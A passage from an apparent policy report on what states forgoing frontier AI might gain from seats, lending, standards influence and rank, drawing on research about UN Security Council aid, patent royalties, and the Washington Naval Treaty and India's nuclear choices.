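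The United States gave more direct aid to friendly members of the UN Security Council, while less friendly members received larger loans from the IMF and the World Bank, which American voters were less likely to notice. Ecuador had a president critical of the United States when it served on the Council in 1991 and 1992. Its American aid fell, but its World Bank money rose from $45 million in 1989 to $173 million in 1991. It voted for the American position on twelve resolutions about Iraq and abstained on two. Dreher and colleagues found no similar increase in lending at the Islamic Development Bank or the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, where the United States has less influence. This makes it more likely that American influence explains the larger IMF and World Bank loans.

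American politics also affects the payments. *Dirty Work and the Domestic Politics of Aid* (Foncillas, Kersting and Kilby, 2026) found that allies received extra aid for their support only when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. Non-allies received extra World Bank loans only when control was divided. A state that gave up frontier AI for twenty years could not rely on payments that change with American elections.

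### Chinese money for regional chairs

China, the other leading AI state, seems to reward governments for chairing regional bodies rather than for sitting on the Security Council. Chen (2025), in *Strategies of a Rising Power*, studied Chinese development finance from 2000 to 2017 and found no increase for Security Council members, but found that governments received more when they chaired the African Union or ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states.

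ASEAN rotates its chair every year in alphabetical order, and the African Union rotates its chair among five regions. China therefore has little influence over who holds the chair, and Chen can compare what a country receives in years when it is chair with what it receives in other years. In the chair years, Chinese government agencies committed seven times more to the country's government, an increase of about $90 million on an average of $12 million. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.8 to 38 times the usual amount.

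Chinese state banks, which lend far more than the government agencies, did not significantly increase their lending to chairs. Chen argues that the agencies are closer to the officials who run foreign policy, and that banks have to think about repayment.

A chair can keep a subject off the agenda, which may be worth more than a vote on it. In July 2012 Cambodia, as ASEAN's chair, blocked a joint statement because Vietnam and the Philippines wanted it to criticise Chinese behaviour in the South China Sea. Two months later, China pledged Cambodia more than $500 million in loans and grants and thanked it for its work as chair. In an AI body, a chair who could delay a vote on the training threshold or a suspected violation might receive similar offers.

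### The World Bank's board

The World Bank's board decides directly who gets money. The Bank's governors have delegated authority over lending to its 25 executive directors (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The largest shareholders each have their own director, but most countries share one with several others, so a small country may rarely or never hold the seat.

Kaja and Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, found that developing countries on the World Bank's board could expect more than twice as much money as other countries from the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the Bank's main lending arm. The extra lending averaged $60 million. It was higher when many countries wanted loans, especially for countries in the most influential seats.

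Kaja and Werker think informal boardroom rules and norms explain this better than voting power does. For example, directors may hesitate to question a loan to a colleague's country because their own country's loans will come up later. If so, a small state might gain more from a seat on the board than from a larger share of the votes. Debates about reform, however, tend to focus on the mismatch between votes and economic weight that Vestergaard and Wade describe.

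Kaja and Werker found that a board seat had no significant effect on funding from the International Development Association, which gives the poorest countries grants and cheap loans. One likely reason is that the association distributes much of its money by formula, which leaves directors less to influence. A fund for sharing the benefits of AI would also have to choose how much to distribute by formula. With a fixed formula, states without a seat would lose less, but a seat would be worth less once members had agreed on the formula.

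### The loan bonus in chips

A $60 million loan is worth much less than a gift of $60 million, because the country has to repay it. What the country gains is the difference between the interest the Bank charges and the interest it would pay elsewhere. The value of the loan as a grant is

G = (m − r) × the sum over all years of Bₜ / (1 + m)ᵗ

where m is the interest rate the country would otherwise pay, r is the Bank's rate, and Bₜ is the amount the country owes during year t. Dividing by (1 + m)ᵗ gives less weight to savings that come later.

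Suppose the Bank charges 5 per cent interest and the country repays the loan in fifteen equal yearly instalments, starting at the end of the sixth year. These terms are invented. Woodward and Rogoyski's price for a cluster of 100,000 chips works out to about $40,000 per chip.

| Interest rate elsewhere | Value of the loan as a grant | Chips it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $5 million | 130 |
| 8% | $14 million | 340 |
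| 10% | $21 million | 510 |

In the middle case, the seat is worth 340 chips, or about a third of one per cent of a standard frontier cluster. That many chips could run existing models for a ministry or a few universities, but is far too few to train a frontier model. If the $60 million is in dollars of about 2010, adjusting for inflation would raise the number to roughly 500 chips.

A country that cannot borrow elsewhere at a reasonable rate would value the loan more than the table suggests. It could also spend all $60 million on 1,500 chips immediately. But it would still owe the money when the chips were out of date, so the loan suits a power station better than a data centre.

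### What a seat may cost its holder

The payments may be bad for the country that receives them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *Selling Out on the UN Security Council*, compared elected members with other countries during the two-year term and the two years after it. Members' economies shrank by 3.5 per cent relative to the others, and on average members became less democratic and restricted the press more. Their published article, *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership*, also found that the harm was greatest in non-democracies.

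If the seat caused this loss, the loss would be far larger than the payments. In an economy of $10 billion, 3.5 per cent is $350 million a year, while the average increase in American aid is about $34 million at today's prices. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith blame the aid itself, arguing that donors give it in exchange for policies they want and that leaders use it to stay in power. A seat could then benefit a government while harming its citizens. That matters for an AI agreement because the government decides whether to accept the terms.

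Bashir and Lim (2013) found that the data do not support this explanation. Even members whose aid did not rise during their term had worse outcomes than non-members, and the difference was again greatest in non-democracies. Something else about the seat may be harmful, or the countries that win election may differ from the others in ways the comparison did not account for. Either way, the 3.5 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the harm from accepting aid for votes.

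There is better evidence that aid does less good when donors give it for political reasons. In *Geopolitics, Aid, and Growth*, Dreher, Eichenauer and Gehring (2018) found that aid contributed significantly less to growth if donors committed it while the recipient was on the UN Security Council. The result also held within Africa, where countries rotate most strictly, so the timing of a seat is closest to random. A dollar of aid that a country gets because of its seat is probably worth less to its economy than a dollar of ordinary aid.

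A seat on the UN Security Council may also bring some protection, which could appeal to states that fear domination by the leading AI states. Smith and Vreeland (2023), in *UN Security Council membership*, studied military disputes between neighbouring countries from 1951 to 2014. While countries were on the Council, the share starting a dispute fell from nearly 6 per cent to about 3.5 per cent, and the share facing one fell from nearly 6 per cent to between 3 and 4 per cent. Smith and Vreeland suggest that a member's powerful friends deter attackers and also restrain the member.

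However, the share of countries facing a dispute had already fallen below 4 per cent in the two years before election. Peaceful countries may be more likely to win election, or candidates may avoid conflict to improve their chances. Smith and Vreeland still find less conflict among members after accounting for the likelihood of election, but they do not claim a precise causal estimate. The friends' protection would also probably end with the term, whereas a state that forgoes frontier AI might remain vulnerable for decades.

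### What an AI body would have to decide

If seats on an AI council paid like seats on the Security Council, few states would accept much less compensation in return for one. The countries in Kuziemko and Werker's sample were on the Council in about 6 per cent of years, so at $34 million for each year served, the chance of a seat is worth about $2 million a year. A permanent seat paying $34 million every year would be worth about $420 million over twenty years, discounted at 5 per cent. That could pay for a domestic facility to run other people's models, but it would replace very little of what a state with a serious AI programme gives up.

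An AI seat could be worth more if its holder controlled something that leading states wanted badly. The Security Council's quiet years suggest that prestige alone attracts no money. A seat on a scientific panel that only gives advice would probably attract little money. Leading states would have more reason to pay for votes on whether to raise the training threshold, allow an exceptional training run, find that a state had broken the agreement, or cut off its chips.

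For other states' votes to be worth money, the leading states would also have to need them. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that would start with only two members, so other states would have no votes on it to sell. A treaty that expired unless a conference extended it would give them votes to bargain with. The two leading states might bid against each other for those votes if they disagreed about the extension. If they agreed, they might still pay for unanimity, but probably less.

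A leading state would rationally pay no more for a vote than the value it places on the decision, multiplied by how much the vote raises its chance of getting the outcome it wants. If raising the threshold were worth $10 billion to the state and one vote increased the chance of success by two percentage points, the state would pay up to $200 million. In an assembly of 190 states, the same vote might change the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, making it worth at most $10 million. Seats on small councils are therefore worth more, but fewer states can have one.

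These payments would not necessarily save the leading states money, because after giving a state a seat to persuade it to join, they would have to pay for its vote whenever they needed it. They might still prefer this to a large payment at signing, because they would pay only for decisions they cared about and could spread the cost over years. A forgoing state would prefer the payment at signing unless it expected its vote to become more valuable.

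Selling votes could also defeat the purpose of the agreement. Suppose a council of fifteen needed nine votes to raise the threshold, and a leading state that wanted to train a larger model already had three. If each additional vote cost about $95 million, which is the extra American aid in an important year in today's money, the six it needed would cost $570 million, between a tenth and a fifth of the price of one frontier cluster. Governments that thought the larger model might kill their citizens would presumably charge much more, but the buyer would need only the six cheapest votes.

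A secret ballot would make votes harder to sell, because the buyer could not check how the seller had voted. It would also stop parliaments and voters from checking how their own government had voted. The members could instead require unanimity to raise the threshold, so that one government that refused to sell could keep it in place. But this would also let one government block a change that everyone else thought safe, and the last to agree could demand a very high price.

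## What influence over technical standards has earned

Influence over technical standards can bring in money by changing what companies have to buy, build and license, whereas a seat on the Security Council brings in money because other governments pay for the holder's vote. A technical standard specifies what a product must do or how its parts must fit together, so that, for example, a phone from one maker works on a network built by another. Most standards are voluntary, but the World Trade Organization requires its members to base their product rules on international standards where possible, so a committee of engineers can decide what companies in many countries must do to sell their goods.

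### How a standard makes money

Royalties are the most visible income. A patent is standard-essential if nobody can make a compliant product without using the invention it covers, and its owner can charge every manufacturer of such products. Standards organisations try to limit these charges. They require members to disclose relevant patents during the negotiations and ask the owners to promise licences on liberal terms (Bekkers, Catalini and colleagues, 2021).

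A company also saves money if the standard matches what it already makes, because it avoids the redesign that its competitors need. If its engineers sit on the committee, they learn the details before publication, so the company can get a compliant product to market sooner.

A standard can also shut out foreign competitors. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes a 1986 Japanese safety standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met. Japan's young ski industry had asked for it, arguing that Japanese snow was different, and the standards committee had kept foreign manufacturers out of its meetings. Japan withdrew the standard after the United States and European governments complained under world trade rules, but by then the season's sales were effectively over and the home firms had gained about one winter of protection.

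### Royalties from mobile networks

The best figures on royalties come from mobile phones. LexisNexis' *Who Is Leading the 5G Patent Race?* (2026) puts the market for cellular patent licences at $15 billion to $20 billion a year. At the lower end, each 1% share of the patents is worth about $151 million a year. LexisNexis, which sells patent data, notes that companies declare their own patents relevant to 5G without anyone checking that the standard needs them.

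According to Gong (2025), the top ten companies held over 70 per cent of 5G standard-essential patents in early 2025. According to a LexisNexis press release (2026), 14 of the fifty largest owners of 5G patents have their headquarters in China, nine in Japan, nine in the United States, seven in Europe, five in Taiwan, five in South Korea and one in Canada. None is based in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

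Even among the leaders, influence over the standard predicts income poorly. The table combines LexisNexis's rankings with licensing revenue from IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race* (2026).

| | Huawei | Qualcomm |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by technical proposals to the 5G standards body | 1 | 4 |
| Rank by number of 5G patents | 1 | 2 |
| Rank by estimated strength of those patents | 2 | 1 |
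| Patent licensing revenue in 2024 | $0.63 billion | $5.6 billion |

Huawei made more technical proposals than any other company but earned about a ninth as much as Qualcomm. By its own account, it has paid nearly three times as much in royalties as it has received. These figures understate what its patents are worth, because a company that makes phones and network equipment can swap licences with other patent owners and so pay less itself. Huawei and Qualcomm agreed on such a swap in October 2026, covering 5G, computing, AI and networking. The deal still needed regulatory approval when Yicai Global's *Huawei, Qualcomm Ink Multi-Year Patent Deal Covering 5G, AI* (2026) appeared. Huawei had made its first licensing payment to Qualcomm 25 years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Qualcomm signs its first 5G patent deal with Huawei* (2026).

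Royalties also go to companies, so governments get only part of them. Qualcomm's licensing business had a pre-tax profit margin of 77 per cent in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Qualcomm (2026). At that margin, a 1 per cent share of the market would bring a company about $116 million in profit. If its home government taxed profits at 20 per cent, it would collect about $23 million a year, which is less than the average increase in American aid to a member of the Security Council.

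Most countries are net payers of patent royalties on technical standards. Qualcomm's published rate for its cellular standard-essential patents is 3.25 per cent of the net selling price of a 5G phone, up to a limit per device. If people in a country buy ten million phones a year at $300 each, manufacturers would owe Qualcomm up to $97.5 million and would probably pass some of that on to buyers. The total burden is modest, though. IAM (2022) reports an estimate by the analyst Keith Mallinson that the four largest listed licensors together collect less than 2 per cent of the value of phone sales.

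### How much a standard adds to a patent

A company may earn royalties from a standard because it influenced the committee, or because it owns a technology that any sensible committee would have chosen. The US Federal Trade Commission and the chip designer Rambus disagreed over which was true of Rambus, which had taken part in setting a standard without disclosing relevant patents. The Commission brought a case alleging that Rambus had gained market power by manipulating the process. Rambus replied that its technology was better and would have been chosen anyway.

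Rysman and Simcoe (2008), in *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard Setting Organizations*, tried to separate the value a standard adds to a patent from the value the patent already had. They collected 724 American patents that companies had disclosed to four standards organisations, and counted how often later patents cited them. Patents with more citations tend to be more valuable. Even before disclosure, these patents received about twice as many citations as others of the same age and field. They then compared each patent's citations before and after disclosure to estimate what the standard added, and found a rise of between 19 and 47 per cent.

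In a model that included both effects, selection accounted for about 80 per cent of the gap between disclosed and ordinary patents, meaning that the organisations attracted technologies that were already important. The other 20 per cent arose after disclosure.

If a patent's value rose in proportion to its citations, disclosure would add $19 million to $47 million to patents worth $100 million, and at most $470,000 to patents worth $1 million. A state whose companies own no relevant patents would gain nothing this way, however many votes it had.

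However, citations are only a rough measure of value. The average could hide a few patents that became far more valuable because every manufacturer had to license them, and many of the disclosed patents may not have been essential to any standard. Citations also began to rise about two years before disclosure, so companies may disclose patents just as the technology is taking off, in which case the standard would explain less of the increase.

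### What participants gain without patents

Companies can benefit from standards work even if the committee does not adopt their technology. Waguespack and Fleming (2009), in *Scanning the Commons?*, studied venture-funded start-ups in networking and data communications. Those that took part in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, were more likely to be acquired or go public, which is how their investors get paid.

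Attending meetings had the strongest effect, and holding leadership positions also helped start-ups that attended a lot. Once Waguespack and Fleming accounted for attendance, IETF endorsement of a start-up's own technology made no significant difference. The results held up under statistical methods designed to deal with the possibility that better start-ups simply send more people to meetings.

These gains did not depend on a vote, since the IETF is open to any interested individual and works by rough consensus. The start-ups probably gained from what their engineers learned and whom they met. A government could get similar benefits for its companies by paying for their engineers to travel to IETF meetings.

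Each country has one vote at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which together produced about 80 per cent of international product standards when Büthe and Mattli wrote. Members vote near the end, on a text that working groups have already written. The groups settle the scope and main principles first, and cannot reopen them unless the members reject the whole draft. They can also overrule an objection that comes without technical reasons. A delegation that arrives only for the vote can therefore accept or reject the draft, but has little chance to change it.

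In 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards experts at companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and received 1,385 responses. Among those asked why they had succeeded in changing a standard, 73 per cent of the Americans and 79 per cent of the Europeans called early involvement important or very important, and no other reason scored as high.

European companies did better overall than American ones. The first drafts of new standards differed less often from their existing practice, and 83 per cent of European companies typically knew about a new standard by the public enquiry, the last stage at which they could influence it, compared with under 70 per cent of American companies. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how each country organises standard-setting. A European country usually has a single standards body that passes on news and settles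 on one national position. The United States has hundreds, which compete and share what they know only with their own members.

Europe also has many votes at ISO and the United States has one, which may explain part of the difference. But European companies were already ahead when the first drafts appeared, well before anyone voted. The survey is old and did not cover China or any poor country, and it measured companies' opinions of the process, not their profits. It still suggests that a country's single vote is worth much less than having engineers who arrive early and agree with each other.

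### A state with few patents

A state that forgoes frontier AI and owns few AI patents would gain mainly from lower adaptation costs. Suppose AI standards one day earned as much in royalties as mobile standards do now, $15.1 billion a year. The other figures below are invented.

| | Many patents | Few patents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of royalties | 5% | 0.01% |
| Royalties over ten years | $7.55 billion | $15 million |
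| Cost of adapting products to a standard others wrote | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Saving if early involvement cuts this cost by a quarter | $250 million | $25 million |

The state with many patents earns thirty times as much in royalties as it saves on adaptation. The other state saves more on adaptation than it earns in royalties, even if all of those royalties result from its delegates' work. If it sent ten engineers to the committees for four years at $200,000 a year each, it would spend $8 million and save $25 million on adaptation, a net gain of $17 million before counting any royalties.

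The $17 million saving is a good return on sending engineers, but poor compensation for restraint. In the earlier example, forgoing frontier AI cost the state without a serious AI programme a net $3 billion, so the saving would cover less than one per cent of that. The state might also get some of the saving without sending anyone. If its companies work much as German ones do, German engineers protecting their own interests will also protect those companies.

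A standard within an AI agreement could matter more. Someone would have to define how to count the operations in a training run, including whether later fine-tuning adds to the total. That definition could determine whether a state keeps the models its companies train just below the legal threshold.

### AI standards in 2026

The main international committee on AI standards is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. Countries belong to it through their national standards bodies, and the American body runs the secretariat. As elsewhere in ISO and IEC, most of the experts come from companies, which pay their costs, so a country with no AI industry has few people to send.

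A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to one of these standards, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Only European national bodies vote on the standards. Large American companies can take part through their European subsidiaries, but a Kenyan or Brazilian software company has no comparable route, even though following the standards may be its easiest way to sell in Europe. States outside Europe can still influence the standards indirectly, because the European committee has adopted some SC 42 documents.

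Patents matter little in most of this work. The best-known SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how organisations should manage the AI systems they build or use, and the European standards cover topics such as risk management and record-keeping. A company can usually comply by changing its procedures, without licensing a patent. Most of the money therefore goes to auditors, consultants and companies whose procedures already meet the standards.

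Patents are more likely to matter where AI systems have to work with other equipment. The latest versions of 5G already include AI-driven optimisation, so some patents on AI methods may earn royalties through mobile standards. If an agreement to limit frontier AI required every advanced chip to report its location or to wait for several parties' approval before a large training run, the owners of patents on those features could also charge every chipmaker. Unlike most other forgoing states, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands have the kind of industry that might own such patents.

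Nobody appears to have estimated what influence over AI standards has earned, and it would be early to do so. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, and the European standards missed their original deadline in 2025. Researchers could start by comparing what companies spend on compliance in countries that joined the standards committees early with what they spend in similar countries that did not.

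Schoemaker (2026) argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that the cost of adapting to a standard falls on those who did not write it, and that many governments lack the staff and money to use the seats they already have. Leading AI states could pay for engineers to fill those seats. Delegations from a hundred states, at $8 million each over four years, would cost $800 million, much less than one frontier cluster. However, the engineers might hesitate to oppose the governments that paid for them. The money would have to come before the working groups settled the scope of the standards.

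## Whether rising powers accept limits in return for rank

A status good is something people value because it places them above others, so it loses value as more people have it. Seats in international bodies are partly status goods. A permanent seat on the UN Security Council marks its holder as a great power because only five states have one, whereas membership of the General Assembly gives a state no rank because nearly every state belongs to it.

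If governments want rank badly enough, leading AI states could offer it in place of chips or money. The best evidence comes from rising powers, which are gaining strength but are not yet treated as equals by the established powers. Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922 in a bargain that also confirmed it as a leading power, and in 1968 India rejected a treaty that would have denied it the status of a nuclear-weapon state. Both governments also had material reasons, so it is hard to tell how much rank mattered to them.

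### Mukherjee's theory

Mukherjee (2022), in *Ascending Order*, proposes institutional status theory to explain why a rising power sometimes accepts rules that hold it back and sometimes attacks rules under which it has prospered. The theory is that rising powers want equality with the great powers and will give up some wealth or security to get it. Whether they think they can get it depends on whether an institution is open, meaning that newcomers can join its leaders, and procedurally fair, meaning that its rules treat newcomers no worse than the great powers.

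| | Fair rules | Unfair rules |
|---|---|---|
| Open leadership | Cooperates, even at a material cost | Tries to rewrite the rules |
| Closed leadership | Tries to widen the criteria for leadership | Defies or undermines the institution |

In a 2023 interview, Mukherjee gives the IMF as an example of openness because its votes follow economic weight, so a growing state can gain more of them (*Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order*, LSE Review of Books). The Security Council, by contrast, is closed to new permanent members.

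Mukherjee tests the theory on the United States in the nineteenth century, Japan between the world wars and India in the Cold War. The American case shows how hard it is to separate concern for rank from military interests. Carnegie India's *Rising Powers and the International Order* (2022) recounts that the United States spent years asking the European powers to protect private property at sea in wartime. In 1856 the Declaration of Paris gave neutral countries much of what the United States wanted, yet it refused to join because it thought some clauses made it a secondary power. But the declaration also abolished privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack enemy trade, and the United States had good military reasons to keep that right because its navy was small.

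### Japan's smaller navy

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of five powers. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives the long-run limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan accepted 60 per cent of the American limit but ranked above two European powers.

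Japan's navy had wanted at least 70 per cent of the American tonnage. *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025) explains that the navy's planners thought an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defending one. If Japan had 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, which was too small to attack safely. If Japan had 60 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.67 times as large, which was enough. By the navy's reasoning, the difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed, could decide a war.

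Mukherjee's chapter on the case, *Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period* (2022), concludes that Japan accepted this risk to stay in the great-power club. There is good evidence that rank mattered to the decision-makers. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief delegate, conceded that the case for 70 per cent was "quite proper if viewed only from the standpoint of naval defense", but thought Japan's international position mattered more. The Americans also offered to scrap far more tonnage than Japan, and Japanese delegates reported that the Americans took care not to offend them. This was a welcome change from the Paris peace conference of 1919, where American and British opposition had defeated Japan's proposal for a clause on racial equality.

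However, Japan also got a promise from the United States and Britain not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes this promise as the return for Japan's lower ratio of warships. The ban covered Hong Kong and the American bases in the Philippines and Guam, but not Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet attacking Japan would have had to fight thousands of miles from its nearest large base, which made up for some of the lost tonnage. Japan also had to agree not to strengthen its bases on its own outlying islands, including Formosa.

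Japan also saved money. Kato warned in December 1921 that Japan was struggling to pay for its existing building programme, could not match further American expansion, and could borrow only from the United States. Armaments fell from 47.8 per cent of government spending in 1920 to 28.4 per cent in 1930. Total spending hardly changed, so spending on armaments fell by about two-fifths, though the treaty was only one of the reasons. According to *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), an essay reproduced by Teaching American History, naval spending had left Japan little choice but to attend the conference.

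Without a treaty, Japan might have ended up with less than 60 per cent of the American fleet after an expensive race. The net cost of the limit, C in the earlier condition for acceptance, may therefore have been zero or negative, in which case Japan would have signed even if it placed no value on rank.

American codebreaking makes the 1922 terms a better guide than usual to what Japan needed. According to the U.S. Army, codebreakers had read the Japanese government's instructions and knew the lowest ratio it would accept. American negotiators could therefore push Japan close to its minimum, so what it got, including the ban on new bases, was probably not much more than it needed. Rank may have helped make up the rest of what Japan needed, but it did not replace the main material benefit.

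A second treaty from the same conference replaced a material benefit, Japan's alliance with Britain, with a form of voice. In return for giving up the alliance, Japan received a promise that the United States, Britain, France and Japan would hold a joint conference if a serious dispute arose over their Pacific islands. The exchange looks poor, and the U.S. Naval Institute calls the new pact face-saving, but Japan might have lost its ally anyway because Britain wanted to calm American suspicions about the alliance.

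### Why Japan left

Mukherjee traces Japan's departure to the US Immigration Act of 1924, which banned Japanese immigration. In this account, the Act strengthened the treaty's opponents and convinced many Japanese moderates that the West would never treat Japan as an equal.

Oh objects that Japan stayed for another decade. The foreign minister, Shidehara Kijuro, saw no use in further protests, and Japan took part in another naval conference in 1927. In 1930 it signed the London Naval Treaty, which extended the limits to smaller warships. According to the National Diet Library, Japan again accepted 60 per cent of the American level in heavy cruisers, and about 70 per cent across these smaller ships as a whole. A cheering crowd met the negotiators at Tokyo Station.

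Oh thinks the policy collapsed because of the Great Depression. The public blamed the governing elite for the slump and turned against its whole programme, including naval limits. Militants from the army and navy murdered the prime minister in May 1932, and a new navy minister forced out the moderate admirals. Japan then demanded equality with the United States and Britain, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

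Budget savings alone don't easily explain this sequence either. Money was scarcer in the Depression, so a government that valued the limits mainly for the savings should have wanted to keep them. But Japan had also needed the goodwill of American lenders, which was probably worth less once foreign lending had dried up.

Supporters of the treaty saw the same ratio as a sign of great-power status, but Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, who led the opposition, thought it humiliating. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace the growing resistance among officers of the Naval General Staff. S (the worth of standing and fair treatment) was thus positive for one faction and negative for the other, so what Japan would accept depended on which faction was in charge.

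Ward's 2023 review of *Ascending Order* criticises Mukherjee's theory for treating each state as a single rational actor. The book's chapter on Japan convincingly describes militarists winning a domestic struggle, which such a theory leaves out. Under an AI agreement, a government that accepts a seat as an honour may likewise be replaced by one that sees the seat as a sign of inferiority, whereas a reactor or a paid-up fund would keep its value under either government.

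### India and the nuclear club

In the mid-1950s, India's leaders complained that the great powers were designing the International Atomic Energy Agency among themselves. The powers let an Indian physicist, Homi Bhabha, preside over a large conference on peaceful atomic energy in 1955, and India joined the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in 1962. According to Carnegie India's summary, India sincerely pursued agreements on nuclear testing and proliferation once it had an equal seat, and kept doing so after China's first nuclear test in 1964.

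Mukherjee, in *India and the International Order of the Cold War*, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed India's position. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted a text that recognised as nuclear powers only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. China qualified, but India could join only as a state without nuclear weapons. India refused to sign, and in 1974 it exploded a device of its own.

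India sat on the committee that negotiated the treaty. In 1965, it and other non-aligned states had persuaded the General Assembly to adopt principles for the treaty, including a balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. In India's view, the final draft did not follow them. Taking part in the talks evidently could not compensate India for terms that put it in a lower class of states for decades.

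Government documents from April 1968 support a more material explanation. *NPT@50*, by an analyst at the Indian defence institute IDSA, shows that officials had already decided against signing and were discussing how to present the refusal. The diplomat M. A. Husain advised the government to keep objecting that the treaty let the nuclear powers build more weapons, though he admitted that most negotiating states thought the issue was outside the treaty's purpose. He also advised against dwelling on the Chinese threat, partly because the nuclear powers might respond by offering better security guarantees.

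India seems to have feared that such an offer would make refusal harder to justify, because it wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. A government that wanted protection above all would have welcomed the offer. The documents don't show whether India valued the option for security or for rank, since a bomb would have brought both, but they suggest that neither more voice nor more protection would have been enough.

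According to the foreword to a book by A. Vinod Kumar, India's nuclear test brought ever-expanding sanctions and led China to help Pakistan develop nuclear weapons. Mukherjee maintains that the test restored India's status, but Ward finds no evidence in Mukherjee's book that other states gave India more recognition afterwards.

Later events show the difference between material access and rank more clearly. After India's 1974 test, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts what its members sell to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2008 the group made an exception that let India buy reactors and fuel for civilian use while keeping its weapons. In return, India accepted inspections at civilian plants and continued its moratorium on testing. India now had most of the trade it wanted, but in 2016 it also applied to join the group. Members decide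 by consensus, and China objected to admitting a state that had not signed the treaty. India and the United States still listed Indian membership as a goal in a joint statement in June 2023.

This is some evidence that a government can want a seat after it has received the material benefit. But membership would give India a veto as well as rank. In 2011 the group tightened its rules on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and made membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition of sale. India saw this as a retreat from the 2008 exception, and could have blocked it as a member. It could also block Pakistan's admission. India has not offered to give up its weapons for the seat, so it values the seat less than the weapons.

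### What states spend to win seats

Campaigns for the UN Security Council show more directly what governments will pay for a seat. Rich donor countries spend money to win one, even though it carries almost no formal power. The aid that flows to members after their election can't be the motive, because rich donors receive none.

Reinsberg's *Do countries use foreign aid to buy geopolitical influence?* (2019) studies donors' campaigns for temporary seats on the UN Security Council. Uzonyi's *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) compares donor countries from 1960 to 2022 and finds that those that gave more aid were more likely to win election. The result held after accounting for population, income, democracy and the time since a country's last term, and was clearest after the Cold War. In contested elections, the candidate that gave more aid within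 its own regional group was more likely to win.

Turkey's campaign for a 2009–2010 seat is an example. The country's aid rose rapidly from 2003, and it also tried to end old rivalries with Greece and Armenia. It competed against Austria and Iceland, and Icelandic officials later recalled governments telling them exactly what Turkey had given and asking whether Iceland could match it. Turkey won 151 of 192 votes in the first round. When the Netherlands campaigned in 1998, it handed out laminated cards showing how much aid it gave.

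The price of a seat is harder to work out. In Uzonyi's data, the average chance of election in a given year is 5.4 per cent, and the main estimate implies that doubling a country's aid raises this to about 6.3 per cent. A country that gives $1 billion a year would have to give another $1 billion every year to gain about one percentage point. No government would pay that for a seat alone, so most of the aid must have other purposes. Countries that take diplomacy seriously may also give more aid and win more elections, in which case the aid itself may have won few votes.

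Uzonyi also cites a finding by Caro-Burnett and Weese that states interested in a Security Council seat tend to halt violence. This is closer to what an AI agreement needs, because the candidates restrain themselves instead of paying. A few seats may also influence many states, since losing candidates have to behave well too.

Some states give up material benefits for the sake of rank. In an interview with E-IR, Mukherjee says that India could have cheap security as an American ally but avoids alliances because no American ally has equal status with the United States. China has spent heavily on institutions such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which do much the same work as existing ones but give China the highest rank. They also give China control over lending, so rank is only part of the benefit. States that can't get rank from one body may be able to create another. If an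 American and Chinese council denied the middle powers standing, they could start a joint AI project that would give it to the project's core members.

### How rank dilutes in an AI agreement

Suppose N states forgo frontier AI and n of them get seats on a council. Let R be what it would be worth to a state to rank above all the others, and suppose that a state values its rank in proportion to how many states it stands above or below. Each member then gains R·(N − n)/N, and each state left out loses R·n/N. With 100 states and R at $10 billion, the results in billions of dollars are:

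| Seats | Gain to each member | Loss to each state left out | Total gain | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 250 | 250 |
| 100 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

If all states care equally about rank, one state's gain in rank is always offset by losses for others. Giving every state a seat raises no one's rank, while reserving seats for a few makes the agreement more attractive to those states only by making it less attractive to the rest.

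Leading AI states could still benefit, because some states care more about rank than others. A government with a serious AI programme may want to rank with the great powers, while a small state may compare itself only with its neighbours. Suppose only the ten states with serious programmes, out of 100, get seats. With the invented figures used earlier, the extra $9 billion in standing would cut the material promise each needs by 0.8 × 9 / 0.6 = $12 billion, or $120 billion in total. But the other 90 would lose their voice. In the earlier example, a state without a programme needed a promise of $1 billion with voice and $5 billion without it, so excluding 90 such states would add $360 billion, three times the saving, even before counting any resentment.

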